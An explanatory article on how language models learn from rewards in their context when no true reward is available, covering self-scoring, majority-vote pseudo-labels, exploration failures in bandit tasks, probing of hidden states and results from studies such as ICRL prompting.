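# How language models estimate rewards when learning in context without a reward signal

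## What is in-context reinforcement learning, and what is missing when no reward is given?

A model does in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) when it improves at a task, with its weights fixed, by using a record in its input of its past attempts and the feedback on them. For example, a language model might write a program, receive the share of tests that the program passed, and then write a second program with the first one and its score in the input.

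In experiments, the score usually comes from an answer key or a set of tests. Most people who use a language model have neither. Someone who asks for a diagnosis or a proof does not already have the right answer, so the model can learn from its attempts only if someone or something estimates how good they were.

### Language models, examples and rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, of which there are often billions. The context is the text the network receives on a given run, such as instructions, a question and earlier answers. The context window is the most text the network can take in at once.

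Text in the context can change how well a model does a task, an effect called in-context learning. *Few-shot* prompts use this effect by showing the model some solved examples before the new question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3, compared an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, and an instruction with as many examples as fitted in the window, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test made of questions from conversations, the scores were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively. Few-shot prompting requires somebody to have already solved the examples.

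In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. The agent isn't shown examples of the right action, so it has to find good actions by trying them. The standard simple example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out with different unknown probabilities. A player who has won twice in three pulls on one machine can keep playing it (exploitation) or try other machines that may turn out better or worse (exploration). The player has to explore enough to find the best machine without wasting too many pulls on bad ones.

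In this scheme, a language model is the policy. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as all the tokens so far and the action as the next token. The reward may arrive only when the answer is complete. Treating a whole answer as one action is often simpler. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming problems, where the action is a complete program and the reward is the fraction of unit tests it passes. The paper also uses ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments in which the agent issues commands such as "move to kitchen" one at a time and gets a new observation after each.

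A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, whether a single answer or a long sequence of observations and actions. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt. Because the model draws its tokens at random, eight rollouts on one question can produce eight different answers.

### The definition and its history

Kwon and colleagues write the general case down compactly. Let q be the task description, τᵢ the trajectory of attempt i and rᵢ its reward. Before attempt t the context holds

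Cₜ = (φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁))

and the model draws its next actions from the policy π(· | q, Cₜ; θ). Here θ stands for the weights, which are the same at every t, so whatever changes in the model's behavior has to come through Cₜ. The function φ turns an attempt and its reward into text. In the plainest version, which Kwon and colleagues call direct ICRL, it pastes in the whole trajectory after the label "Trajectory" and the number after the label "Reward". Other versions condense. In TextualRL, a method from Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TextualRL*, a critique of several rollouts on the same task leads to proposed edits to a shared text of guidance, and an edit survives only if it does well on held-out validation tasks.

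In-context reinforcement learning requires that a model's attempts tend to get better as relevant material accumulates in the context. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this in-context improvement in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Getting a better answer by trying more times isn't enough, because the best of fifty attempts will probably be better than a single attempt even if the model learns nothing.

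In-context reinforcement learning is older than today's language models. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, on many randomly generated tasks. At each step the network received its last action, the reward for that action and the new observation, and it kept its internal state between episodes of the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights slowly across tasks. Within a new task, the network could learn quickly through changes in its internal state, without changes to its weights. On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 units of reward on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method for such problems, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did worse than the Gittins index, collecting 438.9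 units compared with 463.7.

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues named the field and introduced a different training method. They ran a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved the complete history of each run, from the early poor attempts to competent performance. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next action in these histories. Because the agent improves over the course of a history, a network that predicts its next action well must predict a slightly better action than the ones before it. One test task was a dark room of nine by nine squares with an invisible goal, where the agent observes only its own position and must work out the goal's location from the reward. The transformer learned to find new goals with its weights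 frozen, while a comparison network trained only on expert trajectories mostly failed to explore. Near-optimal learning required a context long enough to hold two to four episodes.

According to Moeini and colleagues, the usual explanation is that the network learns during training to implement some reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single run from input to output. This is still a hypothesis, but it is at least a natural one for the small networks of 2016 and 2022, because their training consisted of actions and rewards, and the reward always appeared in the same place and had the same meaning.

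Unlike the small networks, a general language model was trained mostly on text, and in ICRL it receives the reward as more text, a numeral after a word. Song and colleagues prompt such a model with its own earlier answers and their scores, relying on an ability that nobody built in for this purpose. The same model can attempt a proof, a story or a medical question, but we can no longer assume that it treats the number as something to maximize. The small networks also had the advantage of simulated environments that supplied the reward in both training and testing, so nobody had to decide where it should come from.

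### True reward, feedback and estimated reward

When no reward arrives, it helps to keep three quantities apart that the formula for Cₜ runs together.

The *true reward*, rᵢ, is the score that defines success at the task, for example whether the answer is correct or whether the patient has the disease that the model named. The model may never receive it. *Feedback*, fᵢ, is anything observed after the attempt that carries information about its quality, such as a number, a comment, a choice or an error message. The *estimated reward*, r̂ᵢ, is the score that goes into the context in place of the true one, so the context holds φ(τᵢ, r̂ᵢ) instead of φ(τᵢ, rᵢ). Ordinary computer code around the model usually assembles this text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

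In ScienceWorld, the true reward, the feedback and the estimated reward are the same, because the simulation reports the score that the experimenters use to judge the agent. In other settings, they can differ for two reasons. The feedback may carry little information about the true reward, as when a user thanks the model for a wrong diagnosis. The feedback may also be informative but misinterpreted. For example, an error message may point to a missing file on the user's machine, and a harness that scores every error message as zero will then penalize a sound program. Interpreting the feedback better can fix the second problem but not the first.

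Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, whose method takes its rewards from a vote among the model's answers, call reward estimation "a central challenge in ICRL". There are five main places to get an estimate:

- Self-scoring: the same model grades its own attempt.
- Agreement: the harness draws several rollouts on one question and rewards the answers that match the most common one.
- Comments: a person, a program or another model describes in words what is good or bad about the attempt, and the words either replace the number or serve as the basis for one.
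- Choices: what people pick, reject, edit or ask for next gives evidence about what they value.
- Outcomes in the environment: something observable happens after the attempt, such as a crash or a lost game piece, and the estimate comes from that.

### Eight answers and no answer key

A typical school competition problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. (A current model would get this right every time, but an easy example lets the reader check the answer.) There are 500 multiples of 2 and 200 multiples of 5. Subtracting both counts from 1,000 removes the 100 multiples of 10 twice, so adding them back once gives the answer, 400. Suppose a weak model makes eight attempts and often forgets to add back the multiples of 10.

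| Attempt | Answer | True reward | Estimated reward, by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 400 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The ninth attempt is nearly trivial when the context includes the true rewards. Both answers of 400 are followed by a 1, and every other answer is followed by a 0. A model that uses these rewards at all should answer 400 again and avoid 300, even though 300 came up more often.

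Without an answer key, the context holds eight trajectories, each followed by an empty space where its reward would go. The harness can leave these spaces empty or fill them with estimates. If it bases the estimates on agreement among the attempts, 300 becomes the *pseudo-label*, the answer treated as correct for scoring, and the estimated rewards are those in the last column. They match the true rewards on attempts 3, 5 and 8, so the *reward accuracy*, the share of estimated rewards that agree with the true ones, is three in eight. The other five estimates mark the most common error as correct and both correct answers as wrong.

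However, reward accuracy doesn't fully measure how useful the rewards are. A harness that wrote 0 after every attempt would be right six times out of eight, but its rewards would contain no information about which answer to prefer.

If the model had given the same eight answers to a different question whose correct answer was 300, the vote and the estimated rewards would have been the same, but reward accuracy would have been eight in eight. Counting answers therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. A reader of the trajectories might do so by noticing the missing 100 in the reasoning, but the estimate would then depend on that reader's judgement instead of agreement among the answers.

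More rollouts would reduce only part of the error in a majority vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split this error into two parts. The first is chance variation from drawing a limited number of rollouts, which shrinks as the number grows. The second is the bias of the model's most likely answer, the one that would win with unlimited rollouts. They note that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. If the weak model most often answers 300 because it fails to add back the 100, a vote over eight thousand attempts will pick 300 more reliably than a vote over eight.

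Without an answer key, the reward also comes later. With true rewards, the model can use the score from its first attempt to improve its second. Estimating rewards from agreement requires several answers to compare, so the model makes its early attempts without any reward.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

Much of the research on estimated rewards uses them for something else, which is to retrain the model. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning, from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. It draws 64 answers to each unlabeled question, finds the most common one and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. Up to this point the procedure is the one in the table. But then the rewards enter an update of the weights,

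θ ← θ + η ∇ E[r̂],

where E[r̂] is the average estimated reward the model can expect, ∇ gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises that average fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of correct single answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Researchers have since built on the same rule, among them the developers of *TTVS* (2026).

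When reinforcement learning updates a model's weights, the reward is a term in the update equation. A reward of 1 on a wrong answer makes that answer more probable, by an amount the equation determines, and the change stays in the weights for later questions. In context, the model reads the same 1 as text. It may follow the score, ignore it, or copy the answer beside it for unrelated reasons, and the effect ends when the harness clears the context.

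Evidence from retraining therefore applies only in part to ICRL. Measurements of how often a vote picks the right answer still apply if they were taken before the weights began to change, because they don't depend on how the vote is used afterwards. The benefit of rewards of a given accuracy has to be measured separately for ICRL, since a rise from 12.9% to 40.2% through changes to the weights is no evidence that the same model would gain anything from reading the same rewards.

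## Why is it hard for a language model to learn from rewards in its context?

A correct reward in the context doesn't guarantee a better next attempt. Suppose a model has recommended five restaurants to someone, and the context lists each one with that person's rating out of ten. To improve its recommendations, the model has to interpret the ratings (is a 6 good or bad?), link each rating to the restaurant that earned it, sometimes suggest a kind of place it hasn't tried, and use what it has inferred to choose its answer. If any of these four steps fails, the ratings may never go up, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which step failed.

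Researchers have mostly studied these steps in tasks where they knew the true reward, so a bad estimate can't explain the failures they found.

### Learning 77 labels from "correct" and "wrong"

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), an early study, showed that ordinary language models can learn from rewards in their context, but only under certain conditions. The researchers turned classification tasks into contextual bandits, in which each round starts with information that bears on which action is best. In the task Banking77, the information is a message from a bank customer, and the actions are 77 labels for what the customer wants, such as "declined transfer". The model names a label and gets feedback in words on whether it was correct. It never sees a list of the labels, or the right label after a mistake. Each message is new, so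 the model has to generalize from its guesses about earlier messages.

The simplest method, called Naive, keeps every past message, guess and verdict in the context and drops the oldest when the window is full. Over a run of 10,000 messages, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a separate test set fell from 17.2% to 10.4%. The same model reached 64.8% with Naive+, a variant that keeps only the correct guesses. It scored 84.6% when the researchers filled its context with correctly labeled examples.

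However, the accuracy of Naive+ sometimes dropped sharply before recovering. The model can learn about a label only after guessing it, so its guesses need to vary. Monea and colleagues varied them by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Accuracy stopped rising early at low temperatures and could climb further at higher ones, but it also fluctuated more as the temperature rose.

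Their solution, called Stochastic, randomizes the context. For every new message, the harness includes each stored success with probability 0.1. After 3,000 successes, each context holds a different random sample of about 300. A model's answer depends on which examples it sees, so its guesses vary even at an ordinary temperature. Monea and colleagues suggest that the method is steadier because each context is smaller and more diverse. They measured stability by the rank correlation between accuracy and time, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every measurement. For Qwen2.5-7B on Banking77, it was 0.99 with Stochastic and 0.69 with Naive+. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% with Stochastic.

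Larger models learned more. With the Stochastic method, final accuracy on Banking77 was 36.4% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (500 million weights) and 79.4% for the largest (72 billion).

Both successful methods throw away the model's mistakes. The researchers also tested what happens when the mistakes stay in. These are the final accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77, from starting points between 15% and 18%:

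| What the context holds | Every episode that fits | Random tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses only | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Correct and wrong guesses, with verdicts | 18.4% | 45.8% |
| Wrong guesses only | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| All guesses, without verdicts | 3.4% | 30.8% |

It isn't surprising that wrong guesses alone teach the model little. If all 77 labels are equally likely, learning that a guess is correct provides log₂ 77 ≈ 6.3 bits of information, while learning that it is wrong leaves 76 possible labels and provides only log₂(77/76) ≈ 0.02 bits. But this doesn't explain why adding wrong guesses to correct ones makes the model worse, since more true information would never hurt an ideal learner. Part of the drop in the first column may come from wrong guesses taking up space in the context window that correct ones could have used. In the second column, accuracy fell by 20 points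 even though the window never filled up.

Monea and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at reasoning implicitly about their errors. The reasoning was implicit because the model had to answer with a label straight away and couldn't first write down why its earlier guess might have failed. The researchers leave open whether written reasoning would help. *No Need for Explanations* (2025), a paper on mathematics problems, suggests that models can learn from mistakes even without it. Models learned well from examples that showed a wrong answer beside the correct one, and did better with these than with examples that also explained the error. A model that is told only that its answer is wrong, however, has no correct answer to compare it with.

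Monea and colleagues describe the gains without verdicts as negligible, but Stochastic improved from 17.2% to 30.8% without any (last row of the table). Some of its improvement must therefore come from seeing relevant messages and label names rather than from the reward. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless strings such as "label5", models still improved with rewards but didn't improve at all without them.

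With meaningless strings as labels, learning also depended heavily on finding successes. Llama's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 83.8% on a task with six labels, but only from 0.2% to 16.2% on CLINC150, which has 150. Starting the CLINC150 prompt with one correct example per label raised the final accuracy to 65.0%.

### Reading the reward and linking it to an action

Monea and colleagues turned each reward into a sentence so that the model didn't have to interpret a number. Even exact numbers can mislead a model. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that models judge a payoff partly by its size and partly by how it compares with the other payoffs available at the time.

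For example, suppose option A pays 6 while its alternative pays 4, and option C pays 10 while its alternative pays 12. A learner that only remembers which option won will prefer A to C, although C pays more. The models used both the size of the payoffs and which option won, so their distortion was less extreme, but they still chose worse when comparing options from different sets. The paper also cites earlier work in which an instruction to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing nearly removed the bias.

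The scale of an estimated reward is often arbitrary. A harness may write 7 out of 10 after a mediocre answer because the grader rarely gives less. If the model then treats 7 as a good score, it will overestimate the answer's quality, even though the scores still rank the attempts correctly.

The model has to connect each score with the action that earned it. Small models can fail at this because they copy whatever appears most often. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a bandit problem in words, with a history that repeated one action up to 100 times. The model with 2 billion weights chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The model with 27 billion weights chose it 14% of the time. Larger models can also repeat what they see. Kwon and colleagues found that showing a model an attempt made it more likely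 to produce that attempt again, even if it was the worst one in the context.

The order of the history can also affect a model's choice when it shouldn't. In a simple bandit, a player only needs to know how often each machine was pulled and its total reward. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on bandits and altered the histories, for example by reordering them, in ways that left these totals unchanged. The networks' choice probabilities changed, even in networks that performed about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one. Results from such networks are only indirect evidence about general language models, but they show that good overall performance doesn't imply that a network tracks the totals correctly.

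### Trying alternatives

A player can read every reward correctly, keep perfect averages and still never find the best action. For example, a player might face two slot machines without knowing that machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.5. Under the greedy strategy, the player pulls each machine once, then always pulls the one with the higher average.

With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gives a reward of 0 on its first pull and B gives a reward of 1. A's average is then 0. B's average may fall later, but it can't reach 0 because B has already given a reward of 1. So the player never pulls A again and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

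Regret is the total reward lost, over all attempts, compared with always taking the best action. Each pull of B earns 0.1 less on average than the best action, so 49 pulls of B in a run of 50 give a regret of 4.9. Regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of pulls.

One remedy is to give a bonus to machines that the player has rarely tried. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, picks the machine with the highest value of

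average reward + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the player has pulled that machine. Suppose that after the same unlucky start, B alternates between paying and not paying:

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Machine pulled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.05 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.33 | B | 1 |
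| 5 | 1.27 | 1.40 | B | 0 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 1.17 | A | … |

By round 6, B averages 0.5 and A still averages 0, so the greedy player stays with B. Under UCB, A's bonus has grown enough for the player to try it again.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models explore in this way without special training. The main problem had five buttons, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The researchers tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs. With the most basic prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 never chose the best button again after the early rounds in more than 60% of runs. With some other prompts, it kept pressing all the buttons about equally often instead of settling on the best one.

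The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason in writing, and a summary of each button's presses and average reward in place of the raw history. In 3% of runs in a longer test of 200 rounds, this version never pressed the best button in the second half. With the raw history instead of the summary, this happened in 12% of runs. So at least for GPT-4, exploration was hard partly because the model had to keep track of the rewards.

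In a short experiment, an agent can earn a high total reward despite exploring poorly. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, although it abandoned the best button in half of its ten runs. It did very well in the runs where it happened to settle on the best button. Researchers evaluating exploration therefore have to check which actions the agent tried as well as how much reward it earned.

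GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies found related failures. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models 50 rounds to explore ten actions, and even the larger models tried only 65% of them. Without written reasoning, they tried 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new actions after about ten rounds.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents that had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Peer A was right with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. In each of 50 rounds, the agent saw how many questions it had sent to each peer and how many each had answered correctly. The prompt included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The researchers ran the task 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

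The agents tended to choose one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. In many runs they asked peer A, the better peer, almost every time, but in many others they almost always asked the worse one. UCB usually favored peer A while still trying the other. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models when the researchers varied the success rates, but it also often settled too early.

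Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly all the questions to peer A even though A was right only 10% of the time and peer B was right 50% of the time. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model overreacting to early luck. A preference for the name "Peer A" could also contribute, since *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meaning of the options' names biases how models explore.

More capable models can also explore badly in the other direction. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory search for the best of 160,000 protein variants. The agent has 60 measurements, and each one returns a variant's true quality plus a random error of about 7%. A high reading may be luck, so the agent has to divide its measurements between new variants and repeats of promising ones. It tested five models, with written reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum.

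On an artificial set of variants, a simple scripted strategy used 24% of its measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94%, and GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14%, and often picked its final variant from a single reading. All five models ended up with a worse variant than the scripted strategy did.

The three models seem to have repeated measurements so often largely because they couldn't think of promising new variants to try. Giving them a list of untried variants reduced the share of repeats in all three. On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different variants in 60 measurements without the list, and having it closed most of the gap between their final picks and the scripted strategy's. Poor bookkeeping wasn't the main reason for the repeats, because a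 running summary of all the readings, similar to the one that helped GPT-4, changed their share by at most five percentage points. Noise wasn't the main reason either, because the models still used half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when the readings were exact.

Estimated rewards make this trade-off harder because repeats, like extra votes in a majority vote, reduce random error but not bias.

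### Acting on what has been inferred

A model can also work out what to do and then not do it, which Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. In their bandit experiments, 87% of the models' written reasoning was correct, but even when it was, the models chose the greedy action 64% of the time.

In a follow-up test by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could use UCB scores to choose between two peers but had trouble computing the scores itself. The peers had success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. With the ordinary prompt, the model favored the worse peer at the end of 50.0% of runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23.3%. When a calculator computed the scores and the model only had to choose, it fell to 0%.

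In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap inside Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each layer of a language model represents every token by a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers used probes to predict the action value, which is how good the eventual outcome is likely to be if the agent takes a given action now. For a hidden state h, the probe's prediction is Wh + b, and the researchers chose W and b to fit examples for which they already knew the right value.

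One task was to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid in at most 24 steps. The agent could see only the neighboring squares but had a record of every square seen so far. The researchers calculated the value of a move from the length of the shortest remaining path on the agent's map, counting unseen squares as free. The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy a product that matches a request. To value a click on a product, they let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the final rewards.

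They then compared the action that the probe ranked highest with the action that the model preferred. The table gives the percentage of decisions in each group:

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model's choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
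| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

When a model chose a worse move, the probe could identify the better one more than 95% of the time in the grid and about 79% to 89% of the time in WebShop. The hidden state therefore usually contained the information needed for a better choice.

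The researchers trained the probe on true values, so the probe may have learned to combine facts that the model itself never combines. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model estimated the reward and then ignored its own estimate. In the grid, the probe stayed accurate when a known obstacle forced a detour, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that the probe was just reading off the direction of the goal. The evidence is weaker in WebShop, where counting the words that a product shares with the request already predicts the product's value well.

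To test whether the information can affect the model's choices, Luo and colleagues changed the hidden states while the model was running. Shifting them along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. For a second method, which worked better, they took pairs of situations with different values, such as two grids identical except for one blocked square, and measured the difference in hidden state, Δh, and in value, Δv. They then fitted a matrix B so that Δh ≈ BΔv. To steer the model toward an action, they added αBδv to the hidden state, where δv is the desired change in value and α is the steering strength.

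For each decision, the probe picked the action and this second method pushed the model toward it. On 100 test grids, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 59% to 68%. Part of these gains may come from a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move. In WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 episodes. Each of these episodes included at least one choice between several products, so the result doesn't measure the gain across all shopping tasks.

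The agent had no record of earlier attempts and their scores in either task, so the study is about how models use what they can infer from the current situation. The study also doesn't directly solve the problem of a missing reward, because training the probe required the true shortest paths in the grid and thousands of true final rewards in WebShop, which a user without an answer key wouldn't have.

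## Can a model score its own answers?

In self-scoring, the harness prompts the model to grade its own attempts and adds the grades to the context. This requires no second model or human time, and it works on any task that fits in a prompt. But the same misunderstanding can lead the model to give a wrong answer and then grade it highly.

### ICRL prompting

Song and colleagues tried self-scoring as part of a method they call ICRL prompting, which repeats four steps:

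1. The harness builds a prompt from the task description, the earlier attempts with their rewards, and an instruction about what to do next.
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A reward function scores the whole attempt or each of its steps.
4. The harness adds the attempt to a buffer (a stored list), with the word "Reward" in front of each score.

The instruction in step 1 tells the model either to explore or to exploit. An explore instruction asks for a response that is completely different from every attempt in the buffer, and an exploit instruction asks for one that builds on those attempts and can earn a higher reward. The Preset version alternates between the two, while the Autonomous version lets the model choose. Without such an instruction, models often settle on one option too early, as the bandit experiments showed.

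ICRL prompting keeps the model's mistakes, which the methods that worked best for Monea and colleagues discarded. Song and colleagues also left out common aids, such as changing the temperature, reordering the attempts by score or adding written comments, so that any improvement would come from the model's own use of the buffer.

The reward function can be a program, a separate model, or the same model with a different prompt. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues used the simulation's score. In two other tasks, GPT-4.1 both wrote the attempts and graded them. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method in which a model can revise its answer over several rounds using rewards it assesses itself.

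### Grading the steps of a number puzzle

In Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four given numbers, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A complete attempt takes three steps. After each step, GPT-4.1 scores how likely it is that the remaining numbers can still make 24: 3 for sure, 1 for likely and 0 for impossible. The model never receives the true reward, which is whether the final answer is correct.

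The paper gives an example of a buffer for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| Attempt | First step | Score | Second step | Score | Third step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9, 13 | 3 | 13 − 6 = 7, leaving 7, 9 | 0 | 9 × 7 = 63 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 + 4 = 14, leaving 9, 13, 14 | 0 | 14 + 9 = 23, leaving 13, 23 | 0 | 23 + 13 = 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13, 19 | 3 | 19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4, 6 | 3 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 |

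All nine scores are correct. They show where each attempt went wrong, which a single score for the final answer couldn't do. In attempt 3, only the last step is bad. It adds 6 and 4, but multiplying them would give 24.

Song and colleagues compared ICRL prompting with several other ways to use GPT-4.1. The methods that make repeated attempts had 50 of them:

| Method | How it works | Problems solved |
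|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | The model makes one attempt | 6% |
| Long reasoning | The model reasons at length in one response and retries when a solution fails | 47% |
| Reflexion | The model writes down what went wrong, and the next prompt contains these reflections | 44% |
| Self-Refine | The model comments on its answer in words and then revises it | 47% |
| Best-of-N | The model makes independent attempts, and the harness keeps the one with the highest score | 49% |
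| ICRL prompting, Autonomous | The model sees all attempts and scores, and chooses whether to explore | 84% |
| ICRL prompting, Preset | The same, but with alternating instructions | 90% |

For the methods with repeated attempts, these figures are running maximums, which count a problem as solved if any attempt so far was right. A model that learned nothing and had a 5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt would reach a running maximum of about 92% after 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but its fiftieth attempt would still be right only 5% of the time.

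Song and colleagues plot the success rate of each attempt but don't state the values. With Preset, the rate rises and falls as the instruction alternates. A single late attempt can't have a higher success rate than the running maximum, so its success rate is at most 90%.

The comparison with Best-of-N is fairer, because Song and colleagues used the true reward to pick its best answer, so it also got credit for any correct attempt. Since Best-of-N solved only 49% of the problems, ICRL prompting must have led the model to solutions that repeated attempts alone didn't find.

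But the scores may not be what causes the gain. Variety could also contribute, since the exploration instruction forbids repeats, while independent attempts can make the same mistake many times. Song and colleagues tested a version with only the exploration instruction and no rewards, and it did significantly worse than the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. However, this version also lacked the instruction to improve on earlier attempts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports that on other tasks, the gains were almost unchanged even with random rewards.

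In Game of 24, a user can benefit from a high running maximum because they can use a calculator to find the correct attempt among the fifty. On most tasks without an answer key, the user has no way to do this. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) tested a model that draws a box around an object in an image and then revises the box. Using the true answer to pick the better box would have raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but using the model's revisions lowered it by up to 15.6 points. The paper recommends reporting the accuracy of the first attempt, the accuracy when the true answer is used to pick the attempt, and the best accuracy from a rule that picks without the true answer.

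### Grading stories for coherence

The second self-scored task was to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. The given sentences were unrelated. One problem included both a complaint about a lack of milk for cereal and the sentence "I'm a living furnace."

GPT-4.1 graded each passage from 1 to 10 by comparing its coherence with that of a fixed reference paragraph about a quiet morning, where 5 meant equally coherent. The grader's prompt didn't contain the four required sentences, so a passage could score well without them. The estimated reward could therefore differ from the true reward even if the grader judged coherence perfectly.

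Song and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 for the final evaluation on 100 problems. This benchmark uses a language model to compare two texts and corrects for the advantage of longer ones. ICRL prompting won 59.5% of comparisons against Reflexion, 78.4% against long reasoning, 86.3% against Self-Refine and 93.8% against Best-of-N.

These win rates avoid the problem of the running maximum, because ICRL prompting always submitted its fiftieth passage. They are also more independent than the coherence scores, since AlpacaEval compares the texts with each other instead of with the reference paragraph. But both measures come from language models, which may share preferences that human readers don't have. Song and colleagues cite a correlation of up to 0.98 between AlpacaEval and human judgements, but they didn't ask people to rate these passages.

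Best-of-N was the weakest competitor, even though it submitted the passage with the highest of 50 self-given scores. Long reasoning produced only one passage but lost less often. This is indirect evidence that the coherence score was a poor guide for choosing among passages.

Choosing the highest score also tends to select answers that the grader has overrated. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes this effect, called the winner's curse, by writing the score as r = u + e, where u is the true quality and e is the grader's error. Suppose ten passages all deserve a 6, and the grader independently gives each one a 5 or a 7 with equal probability. The chance that at least one gets a 7 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the winning passage will almost always have a 7 even though it is no better than the others.

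In the paper's tests of open models, ICRL prompting's creative-writing score is exactly 50.00 for every model and context length. These scores almost certainly come from comparing the method with itself, although the paper doesn't say so. The other methods' scores would then be their win rates against ICRL prompting. All of them are below 50 except one, Self-Refine with the model Phi-4, at 51.98.

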